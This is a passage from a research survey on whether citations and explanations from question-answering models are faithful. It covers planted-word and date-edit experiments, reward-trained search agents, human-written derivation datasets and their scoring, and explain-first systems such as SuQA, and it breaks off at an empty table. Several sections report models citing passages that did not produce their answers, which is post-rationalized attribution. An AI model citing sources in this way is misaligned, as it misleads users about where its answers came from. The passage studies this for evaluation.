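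This use of "faithful" is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which counts a true report of bad reasoning as faithful. If a model got its answer from the nightlife document, citing that document would describe its process accurately, but Wallat and colleagues would not call the citation faithful because the document does not support the claim. The causal condition also does not settle the case where a model both remembers that the capital is Berlin and reads it in the document, and either source might have been enough.

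*ProvenAI* (2026) scores the two issues separately. One score compares the titles of the cited documents with the titles a dataset lists as supporting, much like the evidence score in HotpotQA. Another measures whether removing a document changes the answer or the citations. But removal has the same weakness with Berlin. If the model knows the answer, or if two documents contain it, removing one document may change nothing even though the model used that document.

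### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by trying to make a model cite passages that did not support its answers. They used Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens long, added it to a different passage, and ran the model again. Adding a phrase such as "Emperor penguin" to the end of an unrelated passage does not make that passage support the answer, so they treated a citation to it as a sign of post-rationalization.

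When Wallat and colleagues added a phrase from the model's earlier answer to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63–70% of the time. The researchers state in their summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their experiment measured how often the model cited a passage with the phrase added, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. They also caution that the added text may change how the model arrives at its answer, and call for better controls.

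Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required exactly one citation per sentence. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and planted them at the end of another passage. They then checked whether the matching sentence in the new answer cited that passage. They also added a control by running the model on the same passages without the planted words.

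In one case, the model correctly answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites the article about Ledger. Another passage summarizes an episode of a Batman television series and mentions neither Ledger nor the film. After Khan and Bhuyan add "Heath Ledger plays the" to this summary, the model gives the same answer but cites the summary, although the article about Ledger is still among the passages.

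The control matters more for some placements than for others:

- **A passage the answer did not cite.** Without the planted words, the input is identical to the original. The model always picks the most likely token, so it gives the original answer again, and the control rate is zero.
- **A random passage from another question.** The model cited such a passage without any planted words in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.
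- **A passage the answer already cited for another sentence.** The model cited the planted passage somewhere in its answer in 79–90% of cases. This looks alarming, but without the planted words the figure was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the model already cited. When they counted only citations for the matching sentence, the planted words raised the rate by 11–20 percentage points.

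Khan and Bhuyan's main results come from passages that the answer did not cite. Three of their four datasets, Natural Questions, QAMPARI (questions with many answers) and HAGRID, rely on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text. The citation moved to the planted passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth. They describe this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven.

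These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+. Part of the gap comes from counting, since Khan and Bhuyan include in their totals cases in which the old wording did not reappear. Counted that way, the 57% would be at most about 40%. The citation format probably matters too, because Command R+ could attach several citations to one phrase and so could cite both the planted passage and the right one.

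### What rewarding correct answers does to citations

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, models that alternate between searching and reasoning. Their developers had trained all three from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct, and not at all on the citations. The table shows the percentage of claims whose citation followed the planted words.

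| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was measurably better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's 3-percentage-point drop on RAGTruth. In most cases, the samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed.

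Khan and Bhuyan obtained this result outside the agents' usual conditions. They turned off searching and gave every model the same five passages, so that the agents could not differ in what they found. Search-R1 declined to answer about half of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The comparison also lacked a model with the same additional training but without reinforcement learning, so it cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Still, a reward that ignores citations seems unlikely to make them much more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding a penalty during training whenever a citation follows planted words.

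### What planted words can and cannot detect

The test detects citations that depend on matching words. If four words can change the citation without changing the answer, the citation is a poor guide to where the answer came from.

A moved citation does not show that the original one was unfaithful. The model may have taken Heath Ledger's name from the right article in both runs and only chosen the citation carelessly in the second. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that, after the edit, the planted passage does contain the claim's words. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages, so citing that passage could be a clumsy way of following instructions. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result. The planted words always come at the end of a passage, so their position may also contribute to the effect.

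The test can also miss post-rationalization. A model could answer from memory and then look for a passage that actually supports the answer. Planted words would not mislead this model, so its rate would be zero even if all its citations were post-rationalized. The rate of one in seven is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use.

Some evidence from inside a model suggests that citing and answering can be separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. One question asks for the capital of Uganda, and the relevant document says that it is Kampala. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the probability that the model would start a citation. The values at the word "Uganda"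 in the question had a strong effect, although the question was identical in both runs. This suggests that the model relies on whether a name in the question also appears in the document. The values at the answer itself were not among those with the largest effects.

That experiment used simple questions with one fact each. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, the model answered correctly 55% of the time but cited exactly the required documents only 0.1% of the time. Some of the misses were formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using the citation marker.

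### Changing the fact itself

A more direct test of where an answer came from is to change the fact in the passages, as in the earlier example of giving *Little Queen* a different label. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this on a large scale, mostly with dates. They replaced every occurrence of a date in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. A false date in the new answer must have come from the passages, and the original date from the model's memory.

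The experiment covered five sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for the Llama model. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of these answers still included a citation, even though the passages no longer contained the date.

The rates depend on how implausible the false date is. The largest Qwen model answered from memory 8.5% of the time when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% of the time when it moved by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave the false date from the passage but also stated the original one and objected that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. The edit shows what a model does when its memory and the passages conflict, and the model may behave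 differently when they agree, as they usually do.

Many evaluations of citations use a separate model to check whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that such a check did no better than chance at distinguishing answers drawn from memory from answers drawn from the passages. They attribute this to the model picking a passage that agrees with the answer it remembers. That explanation does not fit their edited passages, which no longer contained the remembered date, so a good checker should have noticed the mismatch. The result therefore mostly shows that the checker was weak. The explanation would hold for unedited passages, however, where even a perfect checker would approve a post-rationalized citation.

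Abbas and colleagues compared ten detection methods. The best ones measured how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed date. If the original date is already likely without the passages, the answer probably came from memory. This approach averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Abbas and colleagues do not consider it accurate enough to flag individual citations, because it measures what the model had memorized rather than what it used to answer.

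## Derivations written by people, and how they are scored

People can word the same derivation in many ways and disagree about which steps it needs, so derivations are harder to collect and score than lists of sentences. Inoue and colleagues used crowd workers to build two datasets of derivations, RC-QED in 2019 and R4C in 2020.

### Derivations for WikiHop

RC-QED uses WikiHop, a collection of multi-hop questions that software assembled from Wikipedia. The software starts with a fact that connects two entities and collects articles whose hyperlinks lead from one entity to the other. The articles don't necessarily state or even imply the fact.

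Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, in *A Crowdsourceable Protocol for Annotating Multi-Hop QA with Reasoning Steps*, report a pilot study on 2,000 of these questions. They rewrote each question and its answer as a statement, such as "Krisztina Pigniczki is a citizen of Hungary", and asked five workers whether the statement followed from the articles. Workers who thought that it did, or that it probably did, wrote down their steps:

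1. Krisztina Pigniczki was born in Makó.
2. Makó is a town in Csongrád County, in southeastern Hungary.

Some responses were junk, such as random letters or text copied from the instructions, and software filtered out the worst. After filtering, 1,982 statements still had a response, but no worker gave a derivation for 45% of them.

The researchers then checked 30 of the remaining derivations by hand. Only 11 were valid based strictly on the articles, but 27 were valid if workers could also use some common knowledge, for example that a "Moroccan football player" has Moroccan nationality. The derivation about Pigniczki relies on similar knowledge, because a birthplace does not settle a person's citizenship.

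For the full dataset, Inoue and colleagues assigned three workers to each of 12,000 questions. Workers again judged a statement, then selected the sentences that supported it. The interface copied those sentences into text boxes for them to edit, and workers could earn a bonus for brevity. One worker shortened a sentence giving the Azerbaijani name of the river Pirsaat and the districts it flows through to "The Pirsaat is a river in Azerbaijan."

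The only agreement figure for these derivations is for the number of steps. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.223, which is low. This figure does not measure whether workers who wrote the same number of steps wrote the same steps. Inoue and colleagues also found that three-step derivations often lacked a step.

Even a derivation without an obvious gap can be a weak argument. The Pirsaat example is meant to show that the river flows into the Caspian Sea, and its other step is "Azerbaijan is bounded by the Caspian Sea." But a river in a country with a coast doesn't always reach that coast. The worker seems to have known this, and marked the statement as likely rather than true.

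A stranger example is the derivation for the statement that the Grigorovich DI-3, a Soviet plane, is a military aircraft. The first sentence of its article calls it a two-seat fighter, which is nearly enough on its own. The worker instead wrote that the DI-3 is comparable to the Polikarpov I-5, that the I-5 was retired when the Ilyushin Il-2 became available, and that the Il-2's successor is a military aircraft. Perhaps the worker felt obliged to use all three articles. Each step has some basis in the text, but the DI-3 isn't military just because a later plane is. A program that gave the sensible reason, that the DI-3 is a fighter, would still score low against this reference.

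### Derivations for HotpotQA

R4C replaces free sentences with a fixed form. Each step consists of an entity, a relation and another entity, and workers could word all three as they liked. For a question about how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games, one worker wrote:

1. [Lewiston Maineiacs] [play in the] [Androscoggin Bank Colise]
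2. [Androscoggin Bank Colise] [is an] [arena]
3. [Androscoggin Bank Colise] [has a seating capacity of] [3,677 seated]

Another person might reasonably leave out the middle step. The form also can't express a comparison. When the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the steps are that Derrickson is an American director and Wood was an American filmmaker. The reader has to conclude that the answer is yes, and a program that wrongly answered no could give the same derivation.

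This time, Inoue and colleagues selected their workers with a qualification test, which 45 of 256 people passed. The workers first answered each question by choosing from four candidates or "neither", which encouraged them to read the articles. They then clicked on a sentence and filled in the three parts of a step, with suggested phrases to choose from. The pay was 30 cents per question, and three workers answered each one.

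The researchers started with 6,000 HotpotQA questions, discarded responses with wrong answers and kept only the questions that still had three derivations. For the half meant for evaluation, they showed other workers the question and one derivation, without the articles, and asked whether this was enough to answer it. In 95.2% of cases, the majority said yes. Agreement among these judges was again low, with an alpha of 0.263, though alpha tends to be low when nearly all the judgments are the same. The instructions had required the answer to appear in the derivation, so a reader could sometimes have picked it out without every step.

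In a separate check, two experts agreed that 48 of 50 steps followed from the sentences the workers had linked them to. The final dataset has 4,588 questions with three derivations each. About two thirds of the derivations have two steps.

### How R4C scores a derivation

Asking people to judge every derivation a program produces would be slow and expensive, so Inoue and colleagues compare the output with the three reference derivations. The comparison starts with a pair of steps. Software measures how similar their first entities are, then their relations, then their second entities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity of the two steps is the average:

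a = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

Here s₁ and s₃ are the similarities of the entities, and s₂ is the similarity of the relations. One narrower version of the score uses only the entities, and another uses only the relations.

The software next pairs steps in the output with steps in a reference. Each step can belong to only one pair, and the software chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, c. This total works like a count of correct steps in which a partial match earns partial credit. It does this for all three references and keeps the one with the highest c. From there, the calculation is the familiar one:

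precision = c / (number of steps in the output)

recall = c / (number of steps in the reference)

In the paper's example, a program outputs three steps and the reference has five. The best pairing has similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, so c is 1.9. Precision is 1.9 / 3 = 0.633, and recall is 1.9 / 5 = 0.380. The F1 score is 2 × 0.633 × 0.380 / (0.633 + 0.380), or about 0.475.

Choosing the reference by c rather than by F1 favors long references, which offer more steps to match. Suppose another reference had only three steps and the output matched it with a total of 1.8. Its F1 would be 0.6, but the software would still use the five-step reference because its total, 1.9, is higher.

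The measure of similarity between phrases is a bigger weakness. It is a normalized Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one phrase into the other. The table applies it to the reference step [Barracuda] [is on] [Little Queen], calculating similarity as 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer phrase.

| Step in the output | Similarity of the relations | Similarity of the steps |
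|---|---|---|
| [Barracuda] [is a track from] [Little Queen] | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| [Barracuda] [is not on] [Little Queen] | 0.56 | 0.85 |

The false step scores higher than the true one because "is not on" shares more characters with "is on" than the true step's relation does. Both steps match the two entities perfectly, and the entities make up two thirds of the score, so even a badly wrong relation lowers the score only a little.

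Scoring a derivation against several references helps account for differences in wording. Inoue and colleagues had qualified workers write new derivations for 100 questions and scored them against one, two or all three references. They also tested two simple programs that were given the correct supporting sentences. One reduces each sentence to the article's title, the main verb and the first phrase after the verb. The other extracts every relation it can find.

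| F1 score | Entities | Relations | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one reference | 73.4 | 55.5 | 69.0 |
| People, two references | 77.6 | 65.3 | 73.2 |
| People, three references | 81.4 | 70.0 | 75.6 |
| Program that extracts the core of each sentence | 62.1 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Program that extracts every relation | 16.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

Extra references raise the scores for relations most, since people can describe a location as "is in", "is a town in" or "is located in". A fourth reference would probably raise the human score slightly more. The human score of 75.6, which Inoue and colleagues treat as the upper limit for this dataset, measures how much people differ from each other, so a program could exceed it by learning the most common wording.

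The program that extracts every relation does badly because it produces so many steps, with a recall of 52.3 but a precision of only 11.4. Extracting just the core of each sentence works much better, with a full score of 55.4. That is almost three quarters of the human score, even though this program never looks at the question. It does this well largely because people had already marked the supporting sentences. A high score on R4C therefore means more for a program that has to find its own sentences.

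As of early 2026, the leaderboard in Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui's *About R4C* listed only the human score and the scores of these two programs, all from May 2020.

### Good derivations for wrong answers

RC-QED's derivations are ordinary sentences, so Inoue and colleagues scored them with measures from research on summarization and translation. One of these, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the reference, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this series divided by the output's length, and recall is the same length divided by the reference's length.

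The comparison covers two programs that search a network of names extracted from the articles. The simpler one returns the candidate answer closest to the entity in the question and gives the shortest path between them as its derivation. The other is trained to rank paths.

| | Answer precision | Derivation F score (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 3.6 | 41.5 |
| Trained model | 45.2 | 44.7 |

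The trained model was right more than twelve times as often, but its derivations were only slightly more similar to the workers' derivations.

How to interpret this score depends on which derivations it includes. A program can be scored on a question only if it treats the question as answerable and workers wrote a derivation for it, so the two programs may have been scored on different questions. Inoue and colleagues do not mention leaving out wrong answers. If they included them, and correct answers were as rare among the scored questions as among the rest, derivations of correct answers could have contributed only about 4 of the shortest-path program's 41.5 points. The remaining points would have come from derivations of wrong answers.

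A derivation that reaches the wrong answer can easily look like the right one. Suppose a program answers the "Barracuda" question with Mushroom Records and explains, "Barracuda is on Little Queen. Little Queen was released by Mushroom Records." Eleven of its twelve words match the reference in order, so it gets a ROUGE-L score of 92 out of 100, even though the one word that differs makes the answer wrong.

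The way workers wrote the RC-QED derivations probably adds to the overlap. They edited sentences from the articles, and the programs built their paths from phrases in the same articles. The derivations and paths also start from the entity in the question, so some similarity is likely even if the program has found nothing relevant.

### Explanations in other forms

Other researchers have tried forms that are easier to check or cheaper to produce. *WorldTree* (2018) explains the answers to about 1,680 elementary science questions with sets of facts, and *WorldTree V2* (2020) extends this to 5,114 questions. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, arranged such facts into proofs for a dataset called EntailmentBank. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, took their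 explanations from a database to build 2WikiMultiHopQA. For StrategyQA, Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, had workers break questions into smaller ones. Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, marked how the words of a question match those of a sentence. (Despite its name, QED has no connection with RC-QED.)

| Dataset | Questions | Form of the explanation | Written by people | From other sources |
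|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldTree V2 | 5,114 | Set of facts that share words | Explanations, assembled from a store of facts | Links between facts, inferred from shared words |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 192,606 | Two or more entity-relation-entity triples | Templates for the questions | Triples, copied from Wikidata |
| StrategyQA | 2,780 | Series of smaller questions, with evidence | Questions, facts and smaller questions | Evidence paragraphs, which workers selected from Wikipedia |
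| EntailmentBank | 1,840 | Tree of facts and conclusions | Intermediate conclusions and any missing facts | Other facts, from WorldTree V2 |
| QED | 6,173 with an explanation | One sentence, with matching phrases marked | Almost nothing, since people mostly marked existing text | The pattern linking sentence and question, extracted by software |

Explanations in the second version of **WorldTree** have six facts on average, and *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021) gives the range as 1 to 16. Each fact shares words with the question, the answer or another fact. *Red Dragon AI at TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task* (2019) lists the facts' different roles. Central facts state the scientific principle, grounding facts connect it to the question, and "lexical glue" connects facts that might otherwise have no words in common. The facts have no set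 order, so the reader still has to turn them into an argument.

EntailmentBank contains explicit arguments, arranged as trees. For example, "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" and a fact about light hitting reflective objects together lead to the conclusion that a mirror reflects light. That conclusion can then serve as a premise further up the tree. Three trained students wrote the trees, spending about 20 minutes on each question, and another annotator reviewed each step. The trees have an average of 7.6 facts and conclusions.

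Dalvi and colleagues adapted R4C's alignment method to score trees, and found that it can be too strict. They trained a model to build a tree from the correct facts. About 35% of its trees matched the reference completely, but the researchers checked 50 trees by hand and judged 58% of them correct. The main reason for the gap was that the same facts can form several valid trees. If the reference combines three facts in one step, and the model combines two of them first and then adds the third, the model gets full marks for its facts and zero for its steps.

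Software generated the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA by putting linked facts, called triples, from the public database Wikidata into templates, so no person reasoned through them. One question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, the 7th Earl of Exeter. The explanation is that his father was the 6th Earl, whose father was the 5th Earl. Ho and colleagues follow RC-QED in calling these triples introspective explanations, even though they come straight from the database.

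This method produces far more questions than crowd workers could write, but the article text does not always support the database triple. It failed to do so in 8 of 100 questions that Ho and colleagues checked. For example, the database lists Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, while the sentence chosen as evidence states only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. On another 100 questions, graduate students reached an average F1 of 75.6 for the triples, even though they had a list of the possible relations. Ho and colleagues think names were the main problem, because a person can have several in Wikidata and the reference uses only one.

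**StrategyQA.** The questions do not reveal which steps they need. An example is "Can the President of Mexico vote in New Mexico primaries?", which a worker broke down as follows:

1. What is the citizenship requirement for voting in New Mexico?
2. What is the citizenship requirement of any President of Mexico?
3. Is the answer to 2 the same as the answer to 1?

People seem to agree on such steps. When Geva and colleagues had two workers break down the same 50 questions, 44 of the 50 pairs of breakdowns followed the same reasoning path. But workers normally receive the answer and the facts the question writer had in mind, which makes agreement more likely. Geva and colleagues got better evidence by answering 100 questions themselves. They looked at the written steps for only 14% of the questions, yet their own explanations matched those steps in 86% of cases.

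The same test suggests that the written steps are not a record of how a person answers. The experts needed only 1.25 searches per question on average, because they already knew some of the facts. In a separate review, experts thought that 11% of the breakdowns might depend on already knowing the answer.

In QED, an explanation of who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle* starts with a sentence stating that it is a film "written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki". The annotator marks the title in this sentence and "the film howl's moving castle" in the question as referring to the same thing. Software then replaces the title and the answer with placeholders, leaving a pattern in which "X is a film written and directed by ANSWER" implies "ANSWER wrote X". Since an explanation can use only one sentence, 23% of the questions with a valid short answer did not fit the format.

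Lamm and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people. They asked 354 raters to judge whether answers were correct. Raters who saw only the answer in its passage were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% when the relevant sentence was highlighted and 70.2% when the matching phrases were marked as well. The improvement came from recognizing more of the wrong answers, but even with the full explanation, raters caught only about half of them. The researchers had added the explanations by hand, imitating a program that reasons in this way. The experiment shows that a good explanation has a small practical benefit, but not whether any program reasons like that.

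### What people can report about their reasoning

Most of these datasets treat a person's explanation as the standard. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that researchers do this too readily. The argument is based on earlier work in psychology and a review of how researchers collected human explanations, not on a new experiment.

Tan points out that people's explanations depend on the question they are asked, and that researchers ask very different questions. In two studies of positive and negative reviews, one group of researchers asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, and the other asked for all words that reflect the review's sentiment. Both datasets count as human explanations of the same kind of judgment. Tan could not find the exact question in 8 of 18 papers that collected free-text explanations.

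Question-answering datasets differ in the same way. RC-QED's workers earned extra for being brief, while EntailmentBank's annotators aimed to include everything a young child would need to know. This probably explains some of the difference between RC-QED's two short sentences and EntailmentBank's trees of seven or eight. Neither length is the natural length of a human explanation, and a program trained on one dataset would look too wordy or too terse when scored on the other.

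Tan also doubts that people can always explain what they can do. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. People may also know that they should not slap a stranger but be unable to give a theory of why. When they do explain something, they leave out most of the reasoning. In e-SNLI, some workers simply repeated the conclusion they were supposed to explain.

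A more serious problem for "introspective" explanations is that people can be wrong about their own thinking. Tan cites a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that verbal reports on mental processes can be highly inaccurate. In a later study of admission decisions, people used legitimate information about applicants to justify preferences based on race. They may not have known that their explanations were plausible but not faithful.

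It is unclear how far this applies to multi-hop questions. A worker who has just connected a song to an album and the album to a label has less reason to conceal their reasoning, and fewer influences they might not notice, than someone choosing among applicants. Tan accepts that some question answering is logical inference from the evidence, and that people can give valid, if incomplete, explanations of it. None of the psychological studies tested people on derivations like these. But the workers wrote their steps after settling on an answer, or after the researchers had given them one, and nobody checked whether the steps had led them to it.

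Tan concludes that researchers should be skeptical about using human explanations to train models or to judge their output. For multi-hop derivations, the case for skepticism depends on the purpose, because they are weak evidence of how the workers thought but much better examples of arguments that support an answer. As arguments, they need steps that are true and lead to the answer, and other people can check both by reading the articles. Whether a worker actually thought of *Little Queen* before Portrait Records does not matter for this purpose.

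## Models that generate explanations

The people who wrote derivations already had an answer when they started writing the steps. A model can also answer first, write the explanation first, or produce both in a single computation. The order limits how the explanation and the answer can influence each other.

### Three arrangements

Let q stand for the question, p for the paragraphs, a for the answer and e for the explanation. P(a | q, p) is the probability that a program gives the answer a when it receives q and p. The arrangements are then:

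- answer first, explanation afterwards: P(a | q, p) × P(e | q, p, a)
- both together: P(a, e | q, p)
- explanation first, answer afterwards: P(e | q, p) × P(a | q, e)

When a model produces the answer first, the answer can influence the explanation but not the reverse. When a model produces both together, they may be closely linked or hardly at all, since the formula allows any relationship between the answer a and the explanation e. The explanation-first design offers a stronger guarantee because its answering part receives the question and the explanation but not the paragraphs, so the paragraphs can affect the answer only through the words of the explanation. Researchers call such a system faithful by construction.

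This guarantee comes from withholding the paragraphs when the model predicts the answer. Generating the explanation first would not be enough on its own, because P(a, e | q, p) = P(e | q, p) × P(a | q, p, e) holds for any model by the rules of probability. The explanation-first design replaces the last factor with P(a | q, e), which leaves out the paragraphs p.

A reader usually can't tell from an explanation whether the model was given the answer before writing it. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced the CoS-E explanations and trained two versions of the language model GPT on them. One version wrote its explanation from a question and its answer choices, and the other also received the answer. Their explanations were often identical, or differed only in word order or in which choice they named. People who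 saw only the explanation could pick out the answer 42% of the time with either version.

### Explaining an answer that already exists

The system that Storks and colleagues built for science questions receives the correct answer along with the question, so it does only the second half of the answer-first arrangement, explaining the answer. It searches about 17 million short statements for two that connect the question to the answer. A search engine finds candidates for the first fact by matching words. For each candidate, the system looks for a second fact that shares one word with the first and another with the question or answer. For example, a search that starts from the heating of air and electricity production can arrive at two facts about wind.

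Word matching misses facts that express the same idea in different words, so the system uses a hybrid search that also compares numerical representations of meaning. A language model then ranks up to 200 candidate chains and keeps ten.

For 36.4% of the test questions, those ten chains included the one people had chosen, compared with 34.1% for an earlier system that only matched words. The system reached 36.2% without the search by meaning, so nearly all of the gain came from considering more candidates and ranking them better. The measure is strict because any other valid chain counts as a miss. But finding a good chain still seems harder than answering the question. The best programs of the time answered up to 90% of these questions correctly, while an earlier collection with ten automatically generated chains per question included a valid one for only 76% of questions.

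An answer-first design can also include a check. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, propose a procedure called predict-select-verify. A classifier makes its decision from the full text, a selector picks out some of the words, and the system accepts the selection only if the classifier makes the same decision from those words alone. If a program answered "Portrait Records" both from all the articles and from only the two sentences about the song and the album, those sentences would be enough for it to reach that answer. It may still have relied on other text the first time, and Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the selected words support the decision.

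### The top path as the derivation

The program that Inoue and colleagues built for *RC-QED* computes its answer and its derivation together. It works as follows:

1. Software works out what each pronoun refers to, then turns the articles into a network of names linked by phrases from the text.
2. For each candidate answer, the program collects the short paths that lead to it from the entity in the question.
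3. A neural network converts each path j into a list of numbers, vⱼ, and gives it a score, sⱼ.
4. The program turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and uses them to combine the paths:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

v = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

5. Another network estimates the probability that the candidate is correct. It uses v along with representations of the question's entity, the relation in the question and the candidate.

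The program returns the most probable candidate, and its derivation is the highest-weight path to that candidate. If every candidate has a probability below 0.5, the program treats the question as unanswerable.

Two paths lead from "Barracuda" to Portrait Records, one through *Little Queen* and one direct. If their scores are 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the program reports the path through the album, although the direct link also contributed to v. When a candidate has only one path, that path always gets a weight of 1, even if the last network hardly uses it. This network also receives the candidate itself, so it could learn to favor names that look like record companies. The reported path is therefore part of the computation, but its weight does not show how much it affected the result.

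Inoue and colleagues first trained the program only on right and wrong answers, so the training did not favor derivations that people can follow. In one case, the program had to find the single that came after "Bumped". It answered "Hands Up", and its derivation was the two titles with a comma and quotation marks between them, taken from a sentence that listed the group's singles. Such a list is a useful clue to the order of release, so the derivation may describe quite well how the program reached its answer, but it is nearly useless to a reader.

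Inoue and colleagues then added human derivations to the training. For each of about 5,200 questions, they found the path most similar to what the workers had written and trained the program to put more weight on it. Accuracy on WikiHop rose from 51.4% to 52.7%, or about 67 more correct answers out of 5,129, and similarity to the workers' derivations rose from 44.7 to 46.1. They suggest that the derivations steer the program away from patterns that work only on its training questions, which is plausible, but the gains are small.

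The training affects both the answer and the derivation, because the same weights determine v. But it rewards a high weight on the human-like path even if the last network makes little use of that path. It could therefore make derivations look better without making them describe the program more accurately.

Language models can produce an answer and an explanation in one output. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) studied a version of the model T5 that does this. They point out that a large model could learn to answer well and to imitate human explanations well without using the same information for both.

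### Summarize, then answer

In 2021, two lines of work on multi-hop questions came together. The group behind the derivations joined with researchers who had measured disconnected reasoning. Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize-then-Answer*, built a system called SuQA that explains first. Its explainer is a summarization model that reads the question and up to three paragraphs and writes a few short sentences:

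e = the explanation with the highest P(e | q, p)

The answerer, a separate language model, receives the question and these sentences:

a = the answer with the highest P(a | q, e)

One HotpotQA question asks which novel was the basis for a film in which Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa. The explainer wrote one sentence naming the film, *The Golden Compass*, and another saying it was based on *Northern Lights*. The answerer used these sentences to return "Northern Lights".

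The researchers compared the two kinds of human reference to see whether such short explanations are worth generating. They showed crowd workers a question with either its supporting facts or its derivation from R4C, and asked whether the explanation was enough to answer the question. Workers also had to give the answer, and a wrong one counted as a sign that the explanation was insufficient. On 100 examples of each kind, 72% of the supporting facts and 90% of the derivations were sufficient.

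The insufficient supporting facts all contained the answer but depended on context from the rest of the article. For the question about Charlie Rowe, one supporting sentence starts with "His film roles include", and the reader can't tell from the selected sentences whose roles these are. A derivation can use the name instead of the pronoun. The derivations were also shorter, at about an eleventh of the paragraphs' length, compared with a quarter for the supporting facts.

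R4C has derivations for only 2,379 training questions, about 3% of HotpotQA. The researchers trained the explainer on these and then continued with reinforcement learning on questions that had only an answer and supporting facts. The explainer writes an explanation, and software scores it on nine measures:

- Four concern the summary. It should be short, use its own wording, stay close to the paragraphs' vocabulary and cover the words of the question.
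- Two concern sufficiency. One is the answerer's F1 score when it uses the explanation, and the other is 1 if the explanation contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- Three concern readability. They check for grammar, for very improbable wording, and for faults such as repetition or an opening pronoun.

The reward is the geometric mean of these measures:

r(e) = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₉)^(1/9)

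The reward is zero if any measure is zero. An explanation with eight scores of 0.9 and one of zero would receive 0.8 under an ordinary average, but here it receives zero.

For each question, the explainer produces one explanation by sampling, y′, and another by always taking the most likely next word, ŷ. With n as the number of tokens in y′, the loss for reinforcement learning is:

L_RL = −(r(y′) − r(ŷ)) × log P(y′ | q, p) / n

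Reducing this loss makes the sampled explanation more likely if it gets a higher reward than the standard one, and less likely if it gets a lower reward. The full loss is L_RL + 0.1 × L_ML, where L_ML falls as the explainer assigns a higher probability to the human derivations. This second term keeps the explainer close to human wording. Without it, the answerer's F1 score fell from 67.6 to 62.7.

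The table compares SuQA with a version trained without reinforcement learning and with a baseline that learned to copy the supporting sentences. People judged whether the explanations were sufficient on 200 questions. The last column is the F1 score on those questions, counting an answer only if its explanation was judged sufficient.

| System | Paragraphs' length relative to explanation | Sufficient explanations | Answer F1 | F1 with a sufficient explanation |
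|---|---|---|---|---|
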